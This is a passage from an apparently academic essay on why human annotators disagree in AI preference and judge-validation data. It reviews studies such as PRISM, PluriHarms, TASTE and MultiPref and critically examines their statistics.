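Ghafouri and colleagues also draw on the psychologist Paul Slovic, who argued in *The Construction of Preference* (1995) that people often construct a preference when asked for one. Some of the evidence comes from gambling experiments. In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions* (1971), Lichtenstein and Slovic offered people pairs of bets, one with a better chance of winning and one with a larger prize. People chose a bet from each pair and later priced each bet separately. Those who chose the safer bet often put a higher price on the other one.

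Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed one student about these two bets:

| Bet | Win | Lose | Average value | Student's three bids |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,600 points (11 chances in 36) | 150 points (25 in 36) | 385 | 500, 650, 550 |
| B | 400 points (35 chances in 36) | 100 points (1 in 36) | 386 | 400, 400, 400 |

The student chose B over A three times, but bid more for A each time. If the student acted on the last set of answers, they would pay 550 points for A, swap it for B, sell B for 400, and end up with no bet and 150 points fewer.

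Lichtenstein and Slovic suggest that people who set a price start from the prize and adjust downward, so A's 1,600 points weigh most heavily. A choice between two bets has no such starting point. They add that nobody need call the behaviour irrational. Their *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling* reports the same reversals among casino patrons in Las Vegas. Moral judgements can reverse too. *Moral preference reversals*, by Landy, Lemli and colleagues, reports six studies with 719 people and finds that which of two actions seems more moral can depend on how the researcher asks.

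The student was perfectly consistent within each task. If annotators behaved the same way, B would rank first in a dataset of comparisons and A would rank first in a dataset of ratings, and repeating either task would not reveal the conflict.

### Four kinds of response

Ghafouri and colleagues sort annotations into four types and recommend a different treatment for each.

| Type | What lies behind the response | Recommended treatment |
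|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The annotator has no preference and answers because the task requires it | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | The annotator builds a judgement from whatever stands out at the time | Improve the question and interpret with caution |
| Measurement artifact | The annotator misread the answer, the scale or the task | Fix the task or screen annotators |
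| Genuine preference | The annotator has a real attitude, though perhaps not a fully formed one | Train on it and represent disagreement |

The types overlap, and Ghafouri and colleagues describe them as a range from no signal to a strong signal. Measurement artifacts include many of the mistakes that the outlier view is meant to correct. Non-attitudes are different because they have no correct label to restore.

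In the formal version, an annotator's hidden preference between two answers can favor the first, favor the second, or be absent. Telling these cases apart requires several responses from the same person under different conditions.

### What the tests can and cannot detect

Ghafouri and colleagues propose three main tests, each of which changes something that shouldn't affect a settled preference.

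| Test | What a changed answer suggests | What the test can miss or confuse |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the item later | A non-attitude | A person with no opinion who always picks the longer answer will pass |
| Reword the item | A constructed preference | The new wording may change the meaning |
| Reverse the order of the answers | Little effort, or a habit of picking the first answer | A person who judges by length will pass |

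A fourth test compares an annotator's answers to different items that involve the same value. None of the four tests can detect annotators who interpret "helpful" differently from one another but apply their own interpretation consistently.

Repeating items is also a poor way to distinguish a weak preference from none. A person who chooses the short necklace answer 75 percent of the time will give matching labels on two occasions 62.5 percent of the time (0.75² + 0.25²). Someone who guesses will give matching labels 50 percent of the time. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend at least 15 to 20 repeated items per annotator. With 20, the first person would match on 12.5 items on average and the second on 10, but chance alone often changes the count by two or three. Reliably telling the two people apart would take roughly 120 repeated items each.

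Such a check can be cheap. In one of Ghafouri and colleagues' examples, five annotators each label 2,000 items, and repeating 5 percent of them adds $250 to a $5,000 budget. Each annotator then has 100 repeats, which is enough to identify most people who guess throughout but not to classify individual labels.

### Identical answers with different scores

The first data study uses PRISM, which is described in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024). For this dataset, 1,500 people from 75 countries talked with 21 language models. They rated each answer on a slider that ran from "terrible" to "perfect", and the software recorded the position as a score from 1 to 100.

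Ghafouri and colleagues found 683 pairs of near-identical items that the same person had scored. In 136 of them, or 20 percent, the two scores differed by at least 15 points, which the paper counts as inconsistent. They also report that the typical annotator was inconsistent on 56 percent of similar pairs. The higher figure seems to come from a much wider pool of 43,933 pairs described in their appendix. A pool that large probably includes different answers to the same prompt, which people are supposed to score differently.

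The researchers kept only the inconsistent pairs with the same prompt, answer and model. This left 44 cases, with an average difference of 35 points. They classified each case by judging the kind of content, the quality of the answer, the pattern of scores, whether the criteria for a good answer conflicted, and whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about it.

| Type | Cases | Average difference | Example |
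|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | 36.5 | A friendly reply to "Hello", scored 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 | 33.1 | A neutral reply about whether Kanye is a good role model, scored 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artifact | 4 | 31.0 | A reply that only repeated the prompt, scored 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled | 1 | 22.0 | Agreement with a statement about insurrection, scored 63 and 85 |

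Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that their table can't be used to estimate how common non-attitudes are, because it includes only cases with a difference of at least 15 points. The classifications also depend on the researchers' judgement of what people could care about. They classified as non-attitudes all 18 inconsistencies on greetings and other generic content and 7 of 8 on factual content, but none of the 18 cases involving subjective questions, values or creative tasks. They therefore found non-attitudes mostly where little was at stake, although their main concern is values.

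Many of the scores probably came from the same occasion, although Ghafouri and colleagues describe them as coming from different ones. After the first turn of a conversation, people using PRISM see two answers from the same model together. Kirk and colleagues report that when one person scores an identical exchange more than once, it is usually because the model gave the same answer twice to one prompt. They also attribute a spike of scores at exactly 50 to people who never moved the slider.

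Four of the nine PRISM cases that Ghafouri and colleagues quote include a score of 50. One is a polite reply to a thank-you message, scored 100 and 50. The annotator may have rated one copy and skipped the other, which would make the 50 a measurement artifact. The reply to "Hello" is harder to explain this way, because its three scores must come from at least two turns.

### Similar requests with different scores

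The second study uses harm ratings from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), which asked 100 people to rate the same 150 prompts from 0 (benign) to 100 (maximum potential harm). Nobody rated a prompt twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues looked for pairs of prompts with similar meanings. They found seven, which gave 673 pairs of ratings, each pair from one person. In 36 percent of those pairs, the two ratings differed by at least 15 points.

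This percentage overstates the problem. The researchers themselves found that only three of the seven pairs contain equivalent requests. In the other four, one prompt is more harmful, so a careful annotator should score the two differently. About two-thirds of the differences counted as inconsistent come from those four pairs.

On the equivalent pairs, 71 percent of ratings were within 15 points of each other, 12.5 percent differed by 16 to 30 points, and 16.7 percent differed by more than 30. The researchers treat differences above 30 points as signs of constructed preferences. On the other four pairs, 7.9 percent of annotators scored the less harmful prompt more than 15 points higher, which they treat as a sign of a non-attitude. For example, one person gave 100 to a request for a description of children tormenting a cat and 6 to a more graphic version.

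In the most striking equivalent pair, one prompt asks how to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and the other asks how to manipulate its boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown. One annotator scored the first 100 and the second 0. But the average scores were 80 and 65, so the group also thought the first was worse. Li and colleagues created their prompts by having a language model rewrite seed prompts at 11 levels of harm. If these two came from the same seed, they were meant to differ in harm, and some annotators may have been responding to that difference.

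A follow-up survey of 15 people also found that wording affected scores, but it tested only two pairs of harm prompts. Neither data study tested the effect of answer order.

### What happens without the inconsistent annotators

Ghafouri and colleagues' best-known result is that filtering out inconsistent annotators flips the majority's harm classification for 18.6 percent of prompts and shifts mean ratings by 13.2 points on the 100-point scale. For this analysis, they measured inconsistency in a different way. They grouped the PluriHarms prompts into themes such as self-harm and privacy, then calculated

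inconsistency ratio = (variance of a person's ratings within a theme) / (expected variance in random groups of that person's ratings).

A ratio near 1 means an annotator's ratings vary as much within a theme as across randomly chosen prompts. The researchers take this as a sign of weak or absent preferences. They split the annotators at the median ratio and compared the two halves.

The more consistent half gave harm ratings 13.2 points higher on average than the less consistent half. If the halves are equal in size, filtering out the less consistent one raises the overall mean by about 6.6 points.

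The figure of 18.6 percent has a similar problem. The researchers repeatedly drew five annotators for each prompt and classified the prompt as harmful if most of the five scored it above 50. Compared with draws from all the annotators, draws from the consistent half changed the classification of 17 prompts, and draws from the inconsistent half changed 11. If the simulation covered all 150 prompts, filtering out the inconsistent half changed the classification of 11.3 percent of them. The 18.6 percent appears to be the sum of the two results, since 28 out of 150 is 18.7 percent. PluriHarms also contains many borderline prompts by design, and their classifications change most easily.

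A larger difficulty is that the ratio doesn't measure whether people contradict themselves. Suppose a theme has five prompts with severities of 40, 50, 60, 70 and 80, and five prompts on other themes are all milder. A strict annotator gives 100 to everything with a severity of at least 40 and 0 to the rest, while a permissive one does the same with a cut-off of 70. The strict annotator's ratings within the theme are all 100, so the ratio is 0. The permissive annotator's are 0, 0, 0, 100 and 100, so the ratio is about 1.7, even though both annotators apply a fixed rule without exception.

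This could explain why the ratio and the average harm rating are strongly negatively correlated (−0.65). Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency is biased toward permissiveness. The correlation may instead reflect how permissive people use the scale, in which case the filter removes people who hold a particular view of harm rather than people who have no view.

The filter does not seem to affect some demographic groups more than others. Age, education, income, politics and other traits explained almost none of the variation in the ratio, though the study may have missed small effects. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering or weighting by these measures would produce a better reward model.

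### A weak preference or none

A more basic objection comes from random utility theory, which treats a person's choices as a stable preference plus random variation. On this reading, an annotator who picks the short necklace answer in 75 percent of contexts has a weak preference for it, which the Bradley–Terry model can represent as a margin of about 1.1. Discarding this person's labels would remove evidence of ambivalence and make opinion look firmer than it is.

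Ghafouri and colleagues agree that a 75–25 split can be a measurable weak preference, that training on it can be defensible, and that this is often the right way to treat constructed preferences. They reply that random utility models don't distinguish a weak preference from cases where the person has no preference, or where the variation depends on something the model should not learn, such as the wording of the prompt or the order of the answers.

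The second case is more serious. Random guesses mainly dilute the signal. If 30 percent of annotators guess and the rest choose the short answer 75 percent of the time, its overall share falls to 67.5 percent and its log-odds margin falls from 1.1 to 0.7, but it still wins. If the 30 percent always pick the longer answer for lack of any other basis, the short answer's share falls to 52.5 percent. The model also learns to reward length, and more labels would make it learn this more reliably.

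Another objection is that richer noise models, with separate parameters for each annotator and item, could account for all of this. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that the four types need different treatments, and that extra parameters would make it harder to distinguish a response with no information about values from one whose information depends on the wording. They reject inattention as a full explanation because inconsistencies persist among people who pass attention checks. However, PRISM contains copies that some people may never have scored, which weakens that reply.

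### How often people repeat a moral choice

Better evidence comes from *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins et al., 2025), which asked people the same questions again on different days. Participants decided which of two patients should receive a kidney. Each session contained 60 comparisons, and sessions were 45 hours apart on average. Six comparisons appeared twice in every session, with the patients' positions and the order of their features shuffled so that people would not recognise them.

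The main analysis covers 404 people who passed the attention checks and completed at least three sessions. On average, they chose something other than their most common answer between 6 and 20 percent of the time, depending on the comparison. Guessing would produce about 34 to 38 percent with this number of repeats. Most people's choices were far from random, but on the harder comparisons a single label would often have recorded the answer they usually rejected.

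People changed their choices more often when the comparison involved several trade-offs, when they considered more features, and when they took longer to decide. That pattern fits ambivalence better than carelessness. Filtering out the least consistent people would tend to remove those who weighed the most considerations.

Instability also made people harder to predict. When Keswani and colleagues trained a small Bradley–Terry network on each person's choices, the error rate was 16 percentage points higher for people whose answers and apparent decision rules both varied than for people who were stable in both respects. The gap was 5 points for a language model trained on everyone's choices together.

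Other work suggests that few of these changes come from careful thought. *How stable are moral judgments* (2022) describes a study in which people responded to the same sacrificial dilemmas three times. Changes between the first two rounds tended not to persist in the third, and the researchers found little sign that people had changed their minds after reflection.

Average ratings can stay steady even when individuals' ratings do not. In *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026), new raters scored text answers from PRISM, and their average was within half a point of the original participants'. Raters who heard the answers as audio gave scores about 7 points higher. A developer who wants only the average may be able to tolerate a lot of individual instability, as long as the way of asking stays fixed.

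For a model of one person's values, the reason for a change matters more. Some of Keswani and colleagues' participants relied on fewer features in later sessions. Their earlier answers are the better guide if they were getting tired, but the later ones are better if they had worked out what mattered to them. Keswani and colleagues say choices alone cannot show which explanation is right, and recommend also asking people for their reasons.

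## The view that the standard of judgement is at fault

Asking annotators for their reasons can also reveal that they interpreted the standard differently. Suppose a user writes that they have just failed their driving test for the third time. One answer lists common faults and ways to practise, and the other offers sympathy. An annotator who takes "helpful" to mean informative will choose the first, and one who takes it to mean supportive will choose the second. Their labels will conflict even if they agree about which answer is more informative and which is more supportive.

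A clearer instruction would remove that conflict but not a difference of taste. Two people can understand the question "Which answer would you rather receive?" in the same way and still choose differently.

### One question that measures two things

Survey researchers call this problem measurement non-invariance. A question is invariant if people with the same opinion have the same chance of giving each response, whatever group they belong to:

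P(label | opinion, group) = P(label | opinion).

The two annotators in the example have the same opinions about the answers but belong to groups that read "helpful" differently, so the equation does not hold. The equation can still hold when people's labels conflict because their tastes, and therefore their opinions, differ.

The consistency checks that Ghafouri and colleagues propose miss this problem, so researchers need to compare people across several related questions.

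Suppose one annotator judges helpfulness by how informative an answer is, another judges it by how supportive it is, and both label the same 100 pairs of answers. In 60 pairs the more informative answer is also the more supportive one, and in the other 40 the two qualities conflict. The annotators will agree on the 60 and disagree on the 40. Neither has made a mistake, although a 60 percent agreement rate could look like the result of careless work. If both also record which answer is more informative and which is more supportive, informativeness will predict every "helpful" label from the first annotator, and supportiveness will predict every one from the second.

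Psychometricians have standard tests for such patterns. Multi-group factor analysis checks whether answers to a set of questions relate to the underlying attitude in the same way in each group. Tests of differential item functioning compare people from different groups who have similar overall scores, to identify questions that the groups still answer differently.

These statistical tests show that people use different criteria, but not why. An annotator may know that the developer meant "informative" and still think sympathy matters more after a third failed test. The simplest way to find out is to ask annotators what they took the instruction to mean. Researchers can also state the intended meaning, collect the labels again, and separately ask which answer each person would rather receive. An annotator who had misread the instruction will see the new label as a correction, while one with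 a different taste may give the same new label but still want the other answer.

### Marking every acceptable rating

Sometimes a single annotator notices both meanings. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, use the term "rating indeterminacy" for items on which a rater could reasonably defend more than one rating. They trace it to missing context and to incomplete definitions of properties such as toxicity. They examine how developers check LLM judges. Developers usually collect several human ratings per item, merge them into one "gold" rating, and prefer the judge that matches it most often.

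Under forced choice, a rater who finds both "toxic" and "not toxic" reasonable must pick one. Guerdan and colleagues propose asking for a response set instead, which means every rating that the rater considers acceptable. Their model connects the two formats through the probability that a rater picks each option when several seem acceptable. For a yes-or-no question about toxicity,

share choosing "toxic" = T + f × B,

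share accepting "toxic" = T + B.

Here T is the share of raters who accept only "toxic", B is the share who accept both ratings, and f is the probability that a rater who accepts both will choose "toxic" when forced to pick one. The forced choices alone don't determine T and B. If 25 percent of raters choose "toxic", the others may all reject that rating, or many of them may accept it but have given the comment the benefit of the doubt.

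The following invented example shows how this can make a good judge look bad. Each judge's percentages come from asking it about the same comment many times.

| | Only "toxic" acceptable | Only "not toxic" acceptable | Both acceptable | Chooses "toxic" when forced | Accepts "toxic" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human raters | 25% | 40% | 35% | 25% | 60% |
| Judge X | 25% | 40% | 35% | 60% | 60% |
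| Judge Y | 25% | 75% | 0% | 25% | 25% |

Judge X has the same response sets as the human raters, but it resolves doubt in the opposite direction. A standard check compares the forced choices, so it gives Judge Y a perfect score and marks Judge X wrong. Suppose a website wants to hide any comment that at least half of raters would accept calling toxic. This comment meets that threshold in the human ratings, so it should be hidden. Judge X would hide it, but Judge Y would leave it up.

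Guerdan and colleagues prove that the response sets can be recovered from forced choices only if the task is fully specified, meaning that the instructions tell raters what to do when several ratings seem right. A "maybe" option meets this condition if raters know to use it whenever both "yes" and "no" are reasonable. For comparisons between two answers, Guerdan and colleagues suggest a clearly defined "tie" option.

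The same arithmetic applies to preference labels. Suppose 40 of 100 annotators think only the short necklace answer could count as more helpful, 20 think only the long one could, and 40 could defend either choice. Under forced choice, the short answer's share could be anything from 40 to 80 percent, and the Bradley–Terry margin in its favour anything from −0.4 to 1.4, depending only on how the undecided 40 choose.

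Response sets don't solve the problem of the driving-test answers. An annotator who has thought of only one meaning for "helpful" will mark only one answer as acceptable. The method records doubt that annotators notice, but it can miss differences between annotators who are each sure what the question means.

### How often standard checks pick the wrong judge

To measure the effect, Guerdan and colleagues built 11 rating tasks from existing datasets, covering toxicity, factual accuracy, summary quality, dialogue quality, and whether one sentence follows from another. In an earlier version of the paper, they used eight commercial language models as judges and asked each one about every item ten times with forced-choice instructions and ten times with response-set instructions.

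They then took the judge that scored best on each common measure of agreement and tested it on two practical jobs. In content filtering, the judge had to make the same allow-or-block decisions as the human raters. In prevalence estimation, it had to estimate what share of outputs had a property such as toxicity. For each job, they compared the chosen judge with the one that did best.

The existing datasets contained only forced choices from people, so the researchers had to construct the human response sets. They used a parameter β, the probability that a rater who chose the negative option would also have accepted the positive one. In the invented example, 35 of the 75 people who chose "not toxic" would also have accepted "toxic", so β is 0.47. The researchers tried a range of values for β, based on the values they had measured in the judges.

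The judges resolved doubt very differently. When they rated the fluency of summaries, their β ranged from 0.1 to 0.53. On toxicity, forced choice ranked Claude 3.5 Sonnet first and Mistral Small second worst, but Claude's filtering decisions were 30 percent less consistent with human decisions than Mistral's. In the published version, with nine judges, Guerdan and colleagues report that standard validation can select a judge that performs up to 31 percent worse than the one their method selects.

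That is the worst result, and standard checks sometimes identified the right judge. The toxicity task also overstates how often the problem would arise in ordinary moderation, because the researchers chose comments on which raters disagreed. On fluency, choosing the judge by one standard measure meant using GPT-3.5 Turbo instead of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which added 28 percentage points to the error in the estimated share of fluent summaries.

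The larger uncertainty is about the original human raters, who were never asked which other ratings they would have accepted. The response sets were instead constructed by assuming that β is the same for every item in a task, although people probably have more doubt about some comments than others, and that raters who chose the positive option would never have accepted the negative one. The experiments show that judges differ in how they resolve doubt and that this could matter a great deal, but they do not measure how much it matters with real human response sets.

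Guerdan and colleagues' measure compares the share of people who accept each option with the share of judge responses that accept it, then averages the squared differences. It chose better judges than every forced-choice measure they tried. It worked almost as well when they estimated the link between forced-choice and response-set ratings from a sample of 100 or 200 paired ratings (the paper gives both numbers), so developers may not need to collect response sets for a whole dataset. When only forced choices exist, the paper recommends comparing distributions of ratings using KL divergence in one direction. A caption in the earlier version's appendix favours the opposite direction, so anyone following this advice should test both.

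### The same answers in two task formats

If the task creates much of the uncertainty, changing the task should change which items people disagree about. Dsouza and Kovatchev tested this in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning* (2025), using 720 pairs of answers from Anthropic's dialogue data. Their 33 annotators were taking a graduate computer science course and had an hour of training. The researchers asked them about "quality" and purposely left its meaning open.

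In one format, annotators rated each answer separately from 1 to 5. In the other, they saw both answers, chose one or neither, and said whether the difference was small or large. The same two people labelled each pair in both formats, at different times and in a different order.

Overall agreement was similar. Two annotators made the same choice on 59 percent of pairs when they compared the answers directly, and on 54 percent when the researchers inferred the choice from separate ratings. This weakly supports the common belief that comparisons produce more reliable data than ratings, but Dsouza and Kovatchev found no evidence for that belief on other measures.

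Annotators also disagreed with themselves across formats. A person's direct choice matched the choice implied by their own ratings only 60 percent of the time, about as often as it matched another person's direct choice. Most mismatches involved "no preference" in one format, and a person favoured opposite answers in only 12 percent of cases.

Dsouza and Kovatchev called an item ambiguous when two annotators' scores differed by at least 3 points. About 10 percent of items were ambiguous in the rating format and 13 percent in the comparison format, but the two sets had an overlap score of only 0.25, where 1 means identical. They conclude that few items are "universally ambiguous" and that difficulty depends more on the design of the task than on the item.

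The low overlap is suggestive, but it could have other causes. With only two annotators per item, a large disagreement may be due to chance, and it might disappear if the same people repeated the same format. The study did not include such a repetition. The two definitions of ambiguity also measure different things. Suppose one annotator rates two answers 5 and 4, and a stricter one rates them 2 and 1. Their ratings differ by 3 points on each answer, so the item counts as ambiguous in one format, even though both annotators prefer the same answer by the same amount.

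The researchers also used language models as annotators, and the models agreed with one another more than people did. The models' choices correlated moderately with people's, but models and people often disagreed about how much better the preferred answer was. High agreement among LLM judges may therefore mean that they share a standard, but it doesn't show that people share it.

Adding the labels inferred from ratings to those from comparisons left overall agreement almost unchanged. On pairs that had been ambiguous in the comparison format, disagreement went from strong to roughly the level expected by chance, so those pairs still had no clear label.

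### Principles that conflict or do not apply

Developers can replace a vague word such as "helpful" with a list of written principles, but annotators still have to decide how to apply them. Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, call this freedom "alignment discretion". In their example, a user says they feel tired and can't concentrate, and asks why. The annotators' three principles are to be accurate, to refer people to experts, and to reduce the patient's anxiety. One answer sends the user to a doctor and mentions diabetes and a possible brain tumour. Another tells the user that they are certainly healthy and should rest. The list does not rank the principles, so the label depends on which one the annotator puts first.

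*Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) discusses work by Buyl and colleagues, who compare each label with the answer that each principle would favour on its own. This sorts the pairs into three groups. In cases of consensus, every relevant principle favours the same answer. In cases of conflict, at least two principles favour different answers, and in cases of indifference, no principle decides the matter. Annotators need discretion in the last two groups, which make up a large part of the two safety datasets that Buyl and colleagues studied.

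Buyl and colleagues also found annotators choosing against the principles when they all agreed, and call this arbitrary. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* suggests that the annotators misread or ignored the text. Both explanations depend on the researchers having the right principles and applying them correctly. But the annotators for one of the datasets, Anthropic's dialogue data, mostly followed their own intuitions, so a label that breaks a principle may reflect a consideration missing from the researchers' list.

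Automated labelling still involves discretion. In Constitutional AI, a method in which a language model judges answers by written principles, the model draws one principle at random for each comparison. Suppose two of the three medical principles favour the answer that mentions a tumour. Over many draws, about two-thirds of labels will favour it, and a reward model will learn a margin of about 0.7. The labels look like those of a population split two to one, but the split comes entirely from the list of principles. Adding a second principle about anxiety would make the split even, without any change in what anyone values.

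Discretion can change again during training. Buyl and colleagues found that reward models can closely reproduce the priorities in human labels, but a language model trained with RLHF may not acquire them. The priorities of GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet also differed markedly from the human annotators'.

Court judges face a similar problem, and Buyl and colleagues draw on the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin's point that principles have weight. A rule either applies or doesn't, whereas a judge must balance principles against each other. But judges usually publish reasons, follow precedents, and can have their decisions overturned. A preference label comes with no reasons, and a model trained on it may repeat the same choice in millions of conversations before anybody reviews it.

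### What expert judges disagree about

Unclear instructions and untrained annotators can't explain all the disagreement, because experts with a detailed rubric also disagree. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked ten AI safety researchers with between six months and four years of experience in the field to judge 135 research proposals written by a language model. Four of them scored each proposal from 1 to 5, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

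Before discussion, the researchers' preferences between proposals on the same topic matched those of held-out colleagues, who took no part in the discussion, 53 percent of the time, little better than chance. After discussion, agreement was 68 percent for judgements made with strong confidence. Across all confidence levels, however, it fell slightly, to 49 percent, so two people can reach a shared view by talking without moving closer to the views of other experts.

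The final benchmark contains 92 pairs on which one researcher was strongly confident and scored the proposals at least 2 points apart. Baig and colleagues estimate that other experts agree with those labels 77 percent of the time. They based this estimate on scores from researchers who had not discussed the proposal with the original rater, and the scores for the two proposals in a pair sometimes came from different people. Agreement was 83 percent when one other researcher had scored both proposals, but this was true of only 50 pairs.

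The 77 percent applies to a few unusually clear cases. Of 353 same-topic comparisons after discussion, only 19 met both the confidence and score requirements. The figure does not establish that experts agree on three-quarters of safety proposals, or that the remaining 23 percent of labels are errors.

The recorded discussions show what the experts had disagreed about. A language model sorted the reasons into these categories:

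| Reason for disagreement | Share |
|---|---|
| Different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique will work | 23% |
| Different weights on importance, tractability and novelty | 21% |
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% |
| One researcher did not know of relevant earlier work | 9% |
| Both found the text confusing | 6% |
| Unclear how far a proposal answered the prompt | 5% |
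| Other | 19% |

The standard of judgement accounts for about a quarter of the disagreements, if we count those caused by different weights and by uncertainty about answering the prompt. A more precise rubric could reduce those disagreements. It would not reduce disagreements between researchers who agree on what makes a proposal good but expect different experimental results.

The benchmark also shows that a written instruction can fail to convey a standard. Under the rubric, researchers were not to focus on how well a proposal answered the prompt that had inspired it. The language models saw the same rubric, but Baig and colleagues found that the prompt seemed to drive 42 percent of their judgements on pairs from the same prompt. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the expert labels on 60 percent of all pairs and on 69 percent of the 74 pairs from different prompts, which implies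 that it was right on only about a quarter of the 18 pairs from the same prompt. Random errors would leave a judge near 50 percent, so a result that low suggests that the model applied a different standard, although 18 pairs is a small sample. When Baig and colleagues hid the prompt, the models' accuracy on those same-prompt pairs rose by 17 percentage points.

### Judging the answer or what the agent will learn from it

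Expectations about facts, such as how well a trained model will perform, can also affect a label. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an annotator who compares two routes for a self-driving car, a short one along the edge of a cliff and a longer, safe one. The short route is better if the trained car will drive perfectly. But if the car will only imitate the route roughly, a label favouring the short route may send it over the edge.

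An instruction to choose the better route doesn't say which car to imagine. In Dandekar and colleagues' model, the annotator judges each action by the results they expect from this particular agent. The probability of preferring route A is

σ(α[V(A) − V(B)]),

where V is the value of the actions on a route, given how the annotator expects the agent to behave afterwards, and α sets how closely the labels follow those values. The formula has the same form as the Bradley–Terry model, but the scores now depend on a belief about the agent as well as on what the annotator wants.

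In a simple version of the problem, a safe action earns 0 points. A risky action leads to a second decision, where the agent gains 10 points if it acts well and loses 10 if it acts badly. If the annotator expects the agent to act well 90 percent of the time, the risky action is worth 8 points on average. If they expect 40 percent, it is worth −2. With α at 0.25, the chance that the annotator labels the risky action as better is 88 percent in the first case and 38 percent in the second. Two annotators with identical values can therefore disagree because one expects the agent to act well more often.

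In a study with human participants, Dandekar and colleagues confirmed that simple prompts about an agent's abilities changed people's preferences. In simulations, assuming a perfect agent often led to worse results than assuming a realistic one. They also proved that if a mistaken belief leads an annotator to misjudge the value of one action by δ, the trained agent loses at most δ/(1 − γ), where γ is the weight the agent gives each step relative to the one before. With γ = 0.95, the loss can be up to 20 times δ. The proof covers a simple setting with single-step comparisons, noiseless labels, and an agent that obeys every label.

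According to the theory, annotators should hold whatever beliefs would produce the best agent after training. They can't know in advance which beliefs those are, because the result depends on the training method and on all the other labels. Putting such predictions into the labels can also cause problems later. If annotators choose the long route because today's car is clumsy, a more capable car trained on their labels will be too cautious, and nothing in the dataset will show that the preference was only a precaution. Developers can avoid some of this by telling annotators what to assume about the agent and recording that assumption with the labels.

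### Whose standard a tighter guideline imposes

Tighter guidelines are the obvious remedy, and some are easy to defend. Telling raters when to use "maybe", or telling annotators which car to imagine, gives them information they were missing and doesn't require them to give up an opinion.

A guideline that defines "helpful", by contrast, can produce agreement without changing any annotator's mind about what the user needs. Suppose half the annotators choose sympathy for the user who failed the driving test and half choose the practice plan. If the developer now defines "helpful" as "informative", everybody will choose the plan, because the developer has made the decision for them. The training data will go from an even split to unanimity, and the reward model's margin will grow from zero to a large value. This agreement shows that the annotators followed the instruction, but it is easy to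 mistake it for evidence that people share a preference.

Defenders of guidelines can reply that a vague instruction leaves the decision to whichever annotators get the pair, and to whatever they think the word means, rather than to the public. A written definition at least gives outsiders something to read and criticise. But Buyl and colleagues warn of "alignment-washing", in which a training process creates a false impression of ethical compliance. Published principles can contribute to this if annotators don't follow them.

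Longer guidelines also have limits. A narrow principle such as "do not name a disease without evidence" is easier to apply than "be accurate", but it doesn't apply to most pairs. Adding principles covers more pairs, but the principles are then more likely to conflict. At some point the author has to rank them or let annotators decide.

Guerdan and colleagues would postpone part of the choice of standard. If raters record every acceptable rating, a children's website and a forum for political debate can use the same ratings, even if the website hides a comment that some people could call toxic and the forum leaves it up. Developers could do something similar with preference labels by asking separately which answer is more informative and which is more supportive, then deciding later how much weight to give each. They would still be imposing a standard, but they could change it without collecting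 new labels and show users how much the result depends on it.

This takes annotators more time, and Guerdan and colleagues expect response sets to demand more mental effort than single ratings. Dsouza and Kovatchev's results also suggest that separate questions may produce different labels from a direct comparison. Developers would therefore need to test whether the combined scores predict which answer people choose when they see both.

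## How much disagreement is error, and whether the data can tell

The outlier view and its rivals differ first on a factual question: how often one annotator has made a mistake when annotators choose opposite answers. If this is nearly always the case, developers lose little by discounting the minority's labels, but if it seldom is, they are discarding opinions.

Zhang and colleagues measured disagreement in MultiPref, which has roughly 10,000 pairs with four labels each, and HelpSteer2, which has roughly 12,000 pairs. They counted a pair as contested when annotators preferred different answers and at least one preference was significant rather than slight. In MultiPref, 39 percent of pairs were contested, compared with 24 percent in HelpSteer2. Annotators significantly preferred opposite answers in 11 percent of MultiPref pairs and 15 percent of HelpSteer2 pairs. Overall agreement was 0.27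 in MultiPref and 0.39 in HelpSteer2, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Mistakes alone could produce disagreement rates this high, so the rates don't prove that people really are divided. Suppose every pair in MultiPref had one right answer and each annotator independently chose the wrong one 12 percent of the time. If we ignore ties and strengths of preference, all four annotators would agree on 60 percent of pairs and at least one would dissent on the other 40 percent, close to the 39 percent that were contested. Finding out what caused the disagreements required reading the answers.

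### What contested pairs are about

Zhang and colleagues developed ten categories for the causes of disagreement from 100 randomly chosen contested pairs in each dataset. Three of the researchers then coded 50 new pairs from each dataset and could assign several causes to a pair. They agreed moderately well. Cohen's κ, which counted only identical sets of causes as agreement, was 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2. Krippendorff's α, which counts overlapping sets as partial agreement, was 0.68 and 0.62.

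| Cause | Example | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vague prompt | A request to pretend to be a database server | 20% | 22% |
| Verbosity | The necklace question | 38% | 44% |
| Format | Lists or headings in a comparison of two hot pots | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | A bean recipe in the style of "Jabberwocky" | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | Two levels of detail on Schrödinger's cat | 10% | 10% |
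| Refusal over safety | Physical discipline for pets | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal over ability | A garbled sum | 4% | 4% |
| Complying or refusing | A video game about overthrowing the US government | 5% | 4% |
| Two ways of refusing | A question with a prejudiced premise | 20% | 0% |
| Error in an answer | The wrong algorithm for a mathematical task | 14% | 24% |

The columns add up to about 160 percent because the categories overlap. A longer answer often has more headings, and a refusal can be counted twice, once for its reason and once for how it differs from the other answer. With samples this small, each share could be off by several points.

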